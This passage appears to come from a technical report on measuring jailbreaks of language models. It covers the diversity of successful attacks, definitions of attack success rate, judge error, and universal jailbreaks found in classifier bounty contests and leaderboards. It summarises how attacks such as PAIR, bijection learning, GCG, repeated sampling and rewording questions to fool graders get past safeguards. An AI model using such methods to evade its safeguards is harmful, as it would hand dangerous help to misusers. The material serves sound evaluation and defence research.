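The effective number of contexts takes this into account. Let pᵢ be the share of all hits that fall in context i. The entropy of the hits is

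H = −Σ pᵢ × ln pᵢ,

which is higher the harder it is to guess the context of a randomly chosen hit. The effective number is exp(H). Here

H = −0.6 × ln 0.6 − 8 × 0.05 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.31 + 1.20 ≈ 1.50,

and exp(H) is about 4.5. The hits are as spread out as they would be if they fell evenly across four or five framings. Nine equally common framings would give exactly 9, and a single framing would give 1.

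Ecologists use the same formula to measure species diversity. It is one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare species. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this family to machine learning. In this example, the Hill number of order 0 is the raw count, 9. Order 1 is the exponential of the entropy, 4.5. Order 2 is one divided by the sum of the squared shares, 2.6.

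For failures A and B from the earlier example, the effective number of contexts is close to the raw count. A's 60 hits are spread evenly across six contexts, so its effective number is 6. B's 40 hits are spread somewhat unevenly across 28 contexts, so its effective number is about 26.

The effective number can mislead when a failure gets worse in only one framing. Suppose each of nine framings succeeds in 5 trials out of 100. After a model update, role-plays succeed in 60 trials out of 100, and the other framings work as often as before. The effective number falls from 9 to 4.5, even though the failure is just as widespread and more frequent. It also falls in a collection of user reports if role-plays become popular. The effective number describes how evenly the hits are spread, so it can supplement the raw count and the hit rates but can't replace them.

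It also assumes that any two framings are completely different. In practice, a role-play with a villain and a story with a villain have a good deal in common. Friedman and Dieng's *The Vendi Score* (2022) generalises the effective number to allow for similarity. One fills a table K with the similarity of every hit to every other hit, divides each entry by the number of hits n, and computes the table's eigenvalues λᵢ. (In this case the eigenvalues measure how much of the variety lies along each independent direction.) The score is

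exp(−Σ λᵢ × ln λᵢ),

so the eigenvalues take the place of the shares. *VendiRL* (2025) states the conditions under which this works. Each hit must have a similarity of 1 with itself, which makes the eigenvalues add up to 1, and the similarity function must be positive semidefinite, which rules out negative eigenvalues. Cosine similarity satisfies both. As *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) notes, the score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common.

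Two hits with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and a Vendi score of 1.4. For the 100 hits above, if hits in the same framing have a similarity of 1 and hits in different framings have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.6 and eight of 0.05, and the score is again 4.5. If the eight smaller framings instead have a similarity of 0.5 to each other but still 0 to the role-plays, the eigenvalues become 0.6, 0.225 and seven of 0.025, and the score drops to 3.6.

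This removes the need for a threshold, but the similarity function still determines how finely prompts are separated into contexts. In the Vicuna experiment in *WildTeaming at Scale*, successful attacks from the study's own method had an average embedding similarity of about 0.53, even though most pairs must have concerned different requests. If 100 prompts all had a similarity of 0.53 with one another, their Vendi score would be about 17. An analyst who considers them 100 separate contexts would have to rescale the similarities before computing the score.

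### "Unique" crashes and actual bugs

Software testers have long had the same problem, and they can sometimes check their groupings against the actual bugs. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and records the ones that crash it. One bug can cause thousands of crashes, so testers need a rule for deciding which crashes come from a new bug.

*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes common rules for deciding which crashes are unique. AFL, a widely used fuzzer, tracks the jumps that a program makes between parts of its code. It counts a crash as unique if the program made a jump that it hadn't made in any earlier crash, or left out one that it had made in all of them. Stack hashing compares the functions that were active at the moment of the crash. A coarse version uses only the functions' names and tends to merge unrelated crashes, while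 a finer version adds line numbers. Stack hashing assumes that similar crashes come from similar bugs, and the survey reports no known direct test of this assumption.

Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, compared such counts with the number of real bugs, identified by the patches that fixed them. AFL's rule had labelled 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine patches fixed them all, so the count was more than 6,000 times too high. Stack hashes overcounted less, producing about 46 groups per bug on average in a trial where AFL's rule might produce 500. However, they also grouped different bugs together, since about 16% of the hashes from one bug also appeared in crashes from another.

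The inflation didn't cancel out when two fuzzers were compared by the same rule. AFLFast, a variant of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than AFL but was only slightly more likely to find more bugs in a given run. Klees and colleagues therefore recommended testing fuzzers on programs with known bugs. *Magma* (2020) is such a benchmark, built from real programs.

Counting every new wording as a new context resembles AFL's rule, and experience with that rule suggests that a large count of "unique" jailbreaks could come from very few weaknesses. There is no reason to expect the same factor of 6,000 for prompts, however. Researchers could apply the same remedy by training a known number of weaknesses into a model, collecting successful prompts, and checking which way of grouping them comes closest to the true number.

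### One repair for two prompts

Klees and colleagues counted two crashes as the same bug if one patch fixed both, regardless of how similar the crashes looked. Two prompts could likewise count as one context if one repair stops both from causing the failure. This would distinguish contexts by the causes of a failure rather than by wording, as the argument for counting contexts requires.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) came close to testing this in *Rapid Response*, using models that are now at least two generations old. They tested how well a developer could block a jailbreak after seeing a few examples. They gave each defence one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The most successful defence used these imitations to train a filter that checks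 prompts before the main model answers them. The researchers tested the filter on new requests, using both the original strategies and variants it had never seen. In one variant, the harmful request was inside a paragraph to complete, where the original had used a table or a piece of code.

Averaged over three models, the filter cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for the original strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. By the one-repair test, prompts that use the same strategy for different requests are very nearly one context, and most of the variants belong to it too. For these six strategies, this favours defining contexts more by their framing than by their exact text.

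A different repair would group the prompts differently. Another of the defences, in which a language model wrote text patterns to block, also reduced the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold after one example each, but it lost far more of its effect on the variants than the filter did. A strategy and its variant are therefore mostly one context if the filter is the test, but look more like two if the text patterns are. Even with the same filter, the result depended on the training data. When the filter was trained without any imitations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across originals and variants together, compared with about 1.3% with the full number. The choice of repair is less of a problem for software bugs, because a patch can much more plausibly be treated as the one repair for a bug.

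The test also needs a limit on how many ordinary prompts the repaired model refuses. Otherwise, a single repair that made the model refuse everything would stop every jailbreak, and all prompts would count as one context. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting the filter so that it blocked about as many ordinary user prompts as it had before the training.

The experiment can't show whether the six strategies are six distinct contexts, because every filter had seen an example of all six. Testing this would require training a separate filter on each strategy and trying it on the other five. A filter trained on one strategy might well stop another, but not the reverse. Many results would also be partial, such as a 60% drop in attack success, so the analyst would again need a threshold to decide which strategies to merge.

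A filter blocks prompts with certain features but leaves the model as vulnerable as before, whereas a software patch removes the fault. Two prompts might exploit the same weakness in the model and still look so different that no single filter catches both. Retraining the model would be closer to a patch, and grouping prompts by whether the same retraining fixes them might produce different groups.

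## Success rates and coverage: what the published numbers measure

Few jailbreak papers publish their full table of requests, framings and trials. Most summarize it as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR), but the definition of ASR varies between papers. For the same framing and data, one definition can give 12% and another 80%.

### Six numbers from one table

Suppose a tester gives a model five requests in three framings, with ten trials for each combination. Each cell in this invented table gives the number of hits.

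| Request | Role-play | Claimed purpose | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fraud) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (fraud) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (fraud) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (malware) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 (weapons) | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Let hᵢⱼ be the number of hits for request i in framing j. There are n = 10 trials per cell, m = 5 requests and s = 3 framings. The one-trial ASR of a framing is its average hit rate over the requests,

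Aⱼ = (1/m) × Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ / n),

which is 60% for the role-play, 12% for the claimed purpose and 18% for the code.

The K-trial attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in K trials. A tester who has recorded ten trials per request can estimate the five-trial ASR by working out how often a random five of the ten would include a success. The five-trial ASR is still 60% for the role-play, because each request either always succeeds or never does, but it rises to 51% for the claimed purpose.

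The context coverage of a framing uses all the trials:

(1/m) × (number of requests i with hᵢⱼ ≥ 1).

Coverage is 60% for the role-play, 80% for the claimed purpose and 20% for the code. The claimed purpose has the highest coverage even though its one-trial attack success rate (ASR) is the lowest of the three.

The other three numbers summarise all the framings together. The mean ASR is the average of the one-trial ASRs, (60 + 12 + 18) / 3 = 30%. The best ASR is the highest of them, 60%. Union coverage is the share of requests with a hit in at least one framing,

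(1/m) × (number of requests i with hᵢⱼ ≥ 1 for some j),

which is 100% here. Testers use the same formulas when they vary an attack's settings, such as the number of examples in the prompt, instead of its framing.

Union coverage measures how a model holds up against a family of attacks, while context coverage measures how widely a single method works. In this example, an attacker who tries every framing gets an answer to all five requests, but no single framing works on all of them. Union coverage would also be 100% if one framing worked on every request, or if five framings each worked on a different request, so a developer can't use it to judge whether any method is general. It is also based on more attempts, since each request had 30 trials across the framings but only ten in each framing.

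Best ASR is computed by averaging each framing's results over requests and then taking the highest average. Union coverage is computed in the opposite order, by taking the best result for each request across framings and then averaging over requests. Union coverage therefore can't be lower than best ASR when both count success the same way. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers use "Top-1" for both kinds of calculation, and that many papers don't make clear which one was used.

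Some testers measure one attack method at a time. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

### How success grows with the number of trials

Let p be the chance of a hit in one trial on a particular prompt. The chance of a miss is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, the chance that all K of them miss is (1 − p)^K, so the chance of at least one hit is

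1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k trials is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a prompt with a 1% chance per trial, this gives about 60% after 90 trials and 98% after 392. The formula doesn't apply to attacks that revise the prompt after each refusal, because their chance of success can change from one attempt to the next.

Prompts usually differ in p, and the K-trial ASR is then the average of the formula over all of them,

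(1/m) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^K].

Nguyen and colleagues point out that putting the average p into the formula doesn't give this. The table below compares three sets of prompts, each with an average p of 10%.

| Chance of a hit per trial | 1 trial | 10 trials | 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for every prompt | 10% | 65% | almost 100% |
| 20% for half the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 45% | 50% |
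| 100% for a tenth of the prompts, 0% for the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

For a given average p, the K-trial ASR is highest when all prompts have the same p. As K grows, it approaches the share of prompts that can fail at all. A curve of ASR against K therefore gives information about how widely a failure is spread across prompts that a single point on the curve doesn't.

In Nguyen and colleagues' test of plain requests on Llama 2, the model answered none of the 50 requests when sampled once per request, and half of them when sampled 100 times. These results would be expected if every request had a 0.7% chance of being answered per reply. They would also be unsurprising if half the requests had a 5% chance and the other half none, since the 50 single replies would still include no answers about 28% of the time. A patient user could eventually get an answer to any of the requests in the first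 case, but to only half of them in the second. The ASR after 20 replies would help distinguish the two cases, because it would be about 13% in the first and 32% in the second.

### 392 attempts against one

Comparing success rates from studies that use different values of K can rank attacks wrongly. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 chat model, compared with 31% for GCG. GCG is an established attack that optimises a string of characters to add to the prompt.

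For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 optimisation steps on each request and then sampled a single reply. Their own method leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks words. They sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and had a scoring model choose the most promising one for the judge. If each reply had a 1% chance of success, a request would count as a success about 98% of the time with 392 replies, but 1% of the time with one. The figures of 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is more effective. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, by sampling one reply to each of 392 strings it produced during optimisation.

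Chouldechova and colleagues ran the 49 settings themselves and found that most hardly changed the average success of a single reply. The gain therefore came from drawing many replies under settings that made the output more varied.

The same problem affects comparisons between jailbreaks and plain requests. In a study of 17 jailbreak methods, Chu and colleagues allowed each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but sent each unmodified request only once. Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the study, complied with 31% of the unmodified requests. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of the same 160 requests at a high temperature, the model complied at least once with 83% of them. The best jailbreak in the original study reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

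The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% isn't precise. The comparison still suggests that much of these jailbreaks' apparent power could come from having 50 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a success rate over K attempts show that the attack beats K samples of the plain request. Best-of-N, a simple attack that randomly changes the prompt on each attempt, is an even harder baseline.

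Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On Vicuna, DeepInception, which uses nested fictional scenes, succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed DeepInception five replies and the rewriting attack only one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. The reversal isn't due to the number of replies alone, because the rewriting attack also started from one point instead of five. Equal numbers of replies don't guarantee equal effort, since some attacks also call other models or run hours of optimisation.

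### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Even with equal numbers of attempts, the validity of a success rate depends on the requests and the judge. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories that the major developers' usage policies restrict. In some categories, such as adult content, models answered more than 80% of the requests without any jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that the policies, on any reasonable reading, do not forbid, such as a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

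They then checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. Answering one of them would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Several only ask whether the model can do something. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category, and treated this as a failure to enforce the policy. Counting answers to harmless requests as successes adds contexts in which nothing went wrong. The 83% for repeated plain requests has the same weakness, because it comes from the same 160 requests.

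Comparisons between categories are also unreliable if some categories have milder requests than others. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They consider comparisons between categories sound if each category's requests are a fair sample of what users send.

The judge's mistakes can be put into a formula. Let α be the true share of replies that are hits. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real hits that the judge recognises. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as hits. The expected measured rate for single replies is

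TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of the first model's hits and wrongly flags 16% of its other replies, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%. Overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. If the error rates are known, an analyst can correct for them by solving for α:

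α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives 50% for both models. False positives inflate the measured rate most when real failures are rare. If the first model actually failed only 1% of the time and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be almost 17%.

The choice of judge has reversed comparisons in published work. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

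The choice of judge matters even more when each request gets many trials, because the judge has more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 50 plain requests. The share of requests counted as successes was 100% under the refusal-phrase rule, 80% under a classifier trained on human preferences, and 50% under the language-model judge. Some of the replies without a refusal were incoherent text with a few words from the request.

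Even the 50% figure could be inflated by judge errors. If the judge wrongly flagged only 0.7% of replies, about half of the requests would have at least one flagged reply among 100, even with no real successes. However, one of the researchers also read replies and estimated that about 42% of the requests had a real success, largely agreeing with the language model judge. This reading was informal and had no written criteria, but it makes it unlikely that the judge's errors explain most of the result.

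Chouldechova and colleagues conclude with four recommendations for comparing success rates. Testers should define what they are measuring, including what counts as success, which requests the result should apply to, and what resources the attacker has. They should compare only rates that estimate the same kind of quantity, check that answering each request would be a failure, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and attack. The researchers exempt red teaming meant to find examples of failures rather than estimate a rate.

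### The best setting, the average setting and the union

Many attacks have settings that the attacker must choose, and papers often report success only for the best choice. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the success rate for every setting tried, along with union coverage and a variant sensitivity measure,

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

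It is 0 when all settings work equally well and close to 1 when one works far better than the rest. In the invented table at the start of this section, it is (60 − 30) / 60 = 0.5.

The study tested two attacks on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. PAIR uses a second language model to revise the request after seeing the target model's replies. The study ran it with three templates for the second model (role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority) and with one, two or three rounds of revision. Bijection learning teaches the target model a code through examples and then makes the request in that code. The study ran it with six versions of the code and six different numbers of examples.

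| Attack and target | Settings | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 9 | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection, Mistral-7B | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection, Qwen3-0.6B | 36 | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral-7B, the best PAIR setting failed on 19 of the 88 requests that succeeded under at least one setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best bijection setting rarely succeeded, but at least one of the 36 settings worked on 43% of requests. The best setting may also have a higher success rate on the requests used to choose it than on new ones.

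The sensitivity measure depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. PAIR's mean includes settings with one and two rounds, which give the attack fewer chances. With three rounds, the three templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral-7B, a mean of 59%. Counting only these settings lowers the VSM from 0.425 to about 0.14, so most of the sensitivity comes from the number of rounds and little from the template. Including settings that never work raises the VSM. For example, adding two framings with no hits to the invented table would raise its VSM from 0.5 to 0.7, although no attack would have become weaker.

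Maple and colleagues interpret the high union coverage as evidence that different templates succeed on different requests. Luck could explain it just as well, because they ran each setting only once per request. With one round, the three templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests to Mistral-7B, and at least one of them succeeded on 48%. If all requests were equally easy and the templates had no special strengths, one would expect

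1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76 ≈ 49%.

For three rounds, the same calculation gives 93%, and the observed figure was 88%. The unions are therefore no larger than independent retries could produce. Running one template three times on every request would show how much of the increase comes from retrying and how much from using different templates.

The 36 settings tested on Mistral-7B differ in how many letters the code leaves unchanged, and the 81% comes from one that leaves all 26 unchanged, so the request isn't in code at all. The six settings that did this had an average success rate of about 66% and a union coverage of 95% on their own, while the 30 that changed some letters averaged 6% success. The 81% and 100% figures therefore mostly reflect a weak model that answered plain-text requests after seeing a few examples, and they don't show that an encoded request works on nearly everything.

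Maple and colleagues tested only small open models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and left out closed frontier models because of the cost. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models. The general problem still applies to models of any size, because the share of requests that succeed in one attempt under the best setting is a different quantity from the share that succeed under at least one of 36 settings. Maple and colleagues accept that best ASR is a useful measure of the strongest single setting and want papers to report it alongside the other measures. They also note that researchers who choose a best setting have often run the other settings already, so fuller reporting would take little extra work.

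### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, compares each model's safety score with and without jailbreak attacks. In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, it sends a text model 1,200 unmodified prompts from twelve hazard categories. A language model labels every reply as violating or non-violating, and the safety score is the share of non-violating replies. A program then rewrites each prompt with several known attacks, such as role-play, misdirection and translation, and the same kind of labelling gives a second score. MLCommons reports both scores and the difference between them, which it calls the Resilience Gap.

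If a model scores 95% on the plain prompts and 75% under attack, its Resilience Gap is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the two scores reduces the problem of harmless requests, since a request that the model would answer anyway lowers both scores. The published description suggests that the score under attack is an average over the attacks, which makes it closer to a mean ASR than to union coverage. A model could therefore have a small gap even if an attacker who tried every attack would succeed on most requests.

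In its version 0.5 results, MLCommons reported that all 39 publicly available systems it tested did worse under known jailbreaks than on the plain prompts. The results don't name the systems, so readers can't use them to compare particular models.

The latest version, 0.7, appeared in February 2026. It describes a method and a taxonomy of attacks but adds no new scores, and MLCommons (2026) states that it isn't a benchmark release. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) explain that collections of jailbreaks tend to contain too many well-known styles. A model can then look robust because its developer has trained it against those styles.

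Version 0.7 classifies attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model rather than by the kind of harm requested. Testers choose attacks from across the taxonomy, write several variants of each where necessary, and run the plain and attacking versions of every prompt. They report results and check the judge's accuracy for each type of attack. This would show whether a model's failures are concentrated in one type, which the overall gap between plain and attacking prompts hides. Each prompt must go into exactly one category, even if it combines several tactics, as the jailbreaks in *WildTeaming at Scale* usually did. This rule makes counts easier to reproduce but loses some information about what the attacks have in common.

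The taxonomy covers only single-prompt attacks. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, argues that single-prompt benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who continue the conversation. It also recommends publishing success rates for each family of attack strategies with each model release.

### Successes on related requests

In the invented table, the role-play has a context coverage of 60%, but all three of its successes are on requests about fraud. The claimed purpose succeeds on at least one request about fraud and one about malware. A tester who counted topics instead of requests would score the role-play one out of three and the claimed purpose two out of three. The role-play will probably work on a fourth request about fraud, but nothing in the table suggests that it would work on a second request about malware.

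None of the six numbers measures how closely the five requests are related. The formulas use only how many requests succeeded and how often, so they would have given the same results if all five requests had been about fraud or if each had been about a different topic.

Published request sets contain related requests. Nguyen and colleagues used a set of 50 from which earlier researchers had removed duplicates and near-duplicates, but it still has three requests about hacking government databases, three about homemade explosives and four about writing fake news. If one weakness made the model answer all ten, that weakness would add 20 percentage points to the success rate. Maple and colleagues drew their 100 requests from seven categories of harm in proportion to each category's size, but they report only totals, so we can't tell how the 69 successes of the best PAIR setting were distributed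 across the categories.

A grid of hazard categories and attack types, like the one MLCommons uses, makes some of these patterns visible, but its averages can hide whether the attacks succeed on the same requests. Suppose five attacks each succeed on 20% of the requests in a category. Union coverage is 20% if they all succeed on the same requests and 100% if no two succeed on the same request. The mean ASR and the Resilience Gap are the same in both cases.

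The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four AI companies, has a draft system for rating jailbreaks in cyber misuse. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, from Tom's Hardware, explains that the system scores scope, or how widely a jailbreak works, separately from capability gain, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak gets a zero for scope if it works for only one action or target, and a three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack.

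Readers can work out the spread if testers publish the number of hits and trials for every combination of request and setting, and say which requests belong together. Chouldechova and colleagues found that these details are usually missing, so they ran new experiments instead of reanalysing existing data.

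## Universal jailbreaks: one method tested on many requests

Developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. They do this because someone who wants a model's help building a weapon has to ask about many separate steps, and a jailbreak that works for only one step leaves the rest unanswered.

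In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) give the reasoning in more detail, focusing on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their view, a model substantially helps a non-expert only if its answers are specific enough to act on and reliably accurate, since a non-expert can't check them. The model must also answer the vast majority of the different questions that come up along the way.

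They illustrate the last condition with a project of N steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6^N, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten. A jailbreak that worked 95% of the time would give detailed answers to all ten steps in about 60% of cases. Its success rate per step is about 1.6 times as high, but it is about a hundred times as likely to cover the whole ten-step project.

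Sharma and colleagues describe this as an illustration, not an estimate. A real attacker could switch to another jailbreak when the first one failed, or find the missing answer elsewhere, and partial information is sometimes enough. The true chance of completing the project would therefore be higher than 0.6%.

### How many requests, and how much detail

The word "universal" predates these tests. Sharma and colleagues apply it to GCG, the optimised-string attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. An optimised string may work only on the requests used to find it, so it has to work on other requests too before it counts as universal.

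Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and yields highly detailed harmful information. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, changes "the vast majority" to "a majority". On a list of ten requests, that could lower the requirement from nine successes to six. Anthropic's contests have set a stricter standard than either definition.

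| Standard | Requests that one method must succeed on | Detail required |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, definition | The vast majority in a domain | Highly detailed and specific |
| Anthropic's contests | All ten, or all eight | At least half that of an unguarded model, or a similar standard |
| Cunningham and colleagues, "high-risk vulnerability" | More than five of eight | At least half that of an unguarded model |
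| FAR.AI's leaderboard | More than three quarters in a domain | Harmful information |

To measure how detailed jailbroken answers were, Sharma and colleagues first had a model without safeguards answer each request. A language model turned those answers into a checklist of key information, and another compared each jailbroken answer with the checklist. An answer passed the lenient criterion if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. The strict criterion required a level of detail similar to that of the unguarded model's answers.

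The level of detail matters because jailbreaks can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it normally answered 74.2% correctly. Its accuracy fell to 49% and 32.3% under two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply. A method could therefore get past the safeguards on every request in a list and still produce too many wrong answers for a non-expert to use.

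### The private test

Sharma and colleagues tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by two classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful text. One checked each prompt, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it. The researchers invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part. From usage logs and a survey, the researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, which is why they usually cite "over 3,000 hours".

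Participants submitted 113 reports. Under the lenient criterion, none answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. Under the strict criterion, the best report answered five, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Six out of ten is therefore one participant's union coverage across all their methods, and the best single method did slightly worse. Under the lenient criterion, the participants' pooled reports answered all ten questions, although no single method did. Four reports answered the hardest question, and more than 30 answered the easiest. Attackers who shared their methods would have got answers to more questions than any of them did alone.

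Those answers may be less useful than their scores suggest. According to Sharma and colleagues, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they looked harmless or by obtaining very long answers that happened to cover many checklist items. If the rewording changed a question's meaning, the participant succeeded on a different request. One report seemed to answer every question, but the researchers traced this to a software fault that let some text through after the classifier had flagged it.

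The guarded model also refused about 44% of ordinary user traffic, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They tested it with automated jailbreaks aimed at ten requests about chemical weapons, using techniques that were absent from the classifiers' training data. The success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to under 5% with them, and no single technique got the model to answer all ten requests. However, the attacks were a fixed set that nobody adapted to this version.

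### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the research, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

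Anthropic decided that only one of the four participants had used a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's method borderline, because the prompts for some questions needed substantial changes and the last one included parts of the answer. The other two participants' methods didn't meet the contest's criteria. All four had gotten detailed answers to all eight questions, so the score alone didn't show whether a participant had used one method throughout. That also depended on how much a prompt could change before it counted as a different method, which is the question of grain applied to attacks instead of contexts.

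In some ways the public contest was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in a commercial service. Participants could keep trying a question until an answer passed, so a pass shows only that the method worked at least once.

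Participants in the private test had found no universal jailbreak in a similar number of hours. The two contests used different questions and rules, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, the February result is a reason to treat "none found" as limited to the people who searched and the time they had.

### The successor system

In a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Cunningham and colleagues tested four classifier systems in similar bounty programmes, with eight requests each. The first system resembled the one from the private test. The second replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and reply together, which makes disguised replies easier to recognise. The other two used a first check that needs little compute and sent only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. All successes in the table are measured at half the detail of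 an unguarded model's replies.

| System | Attempts | Methods that answered more than five of eight | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Two stages, final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. The single method that answered more than five requests took 30 hours to find.

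Because the systems received different numbers of attempts, Cunningham and colleagues compare the number of such methods found per thousand attempts. This rate fell from 0.019 for the first system to 0.005 for the final one, but the second figure comes from a single discovery in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, and the chance of one or none would be about 12% if discoveries occur independently. The final system may well be more robust, but these counts alone aren't enough to show it. For the last two systems, the researchers also replaced four of the eight requests and changed the rewards, which makes the results harder to compare.

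Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### The effort needed to find one

If testers usually succeed given enough time, the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, says his team has jailbroken every model it has tried. One model took about ten minutes, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, for certain categories of harmful request. UKTN (2025), a technology news site, reports the figure as the increase in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak.

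The comparison involves only two models, and the team broke the first with a public attack it already knew. The ten minutes therefore went mostly to applying that attack, while the seven hours presumably included finding one that worked. The ratio shows that an old attack no longer sufficed, which is real progress, but it doesn't measure how much harder it has become to find a working attack.

Later findings from the AI Security Institute suggest that strong safeguards still fail against experts. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If software does most of the searching, hours of human effort become a less useful measure. The institute also tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, its experts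 found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted over several turns. This meets the strictest definition of a universal jailbreak in use, success on all requests, although OpenAI chose the requests.

For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI built a program that combines known jailbreak techniques into new attacks, ran the same attacks on four models, and estimated what an attacker using the program would spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every domain tested, and $24 was enough for the cyber domain alone. Finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

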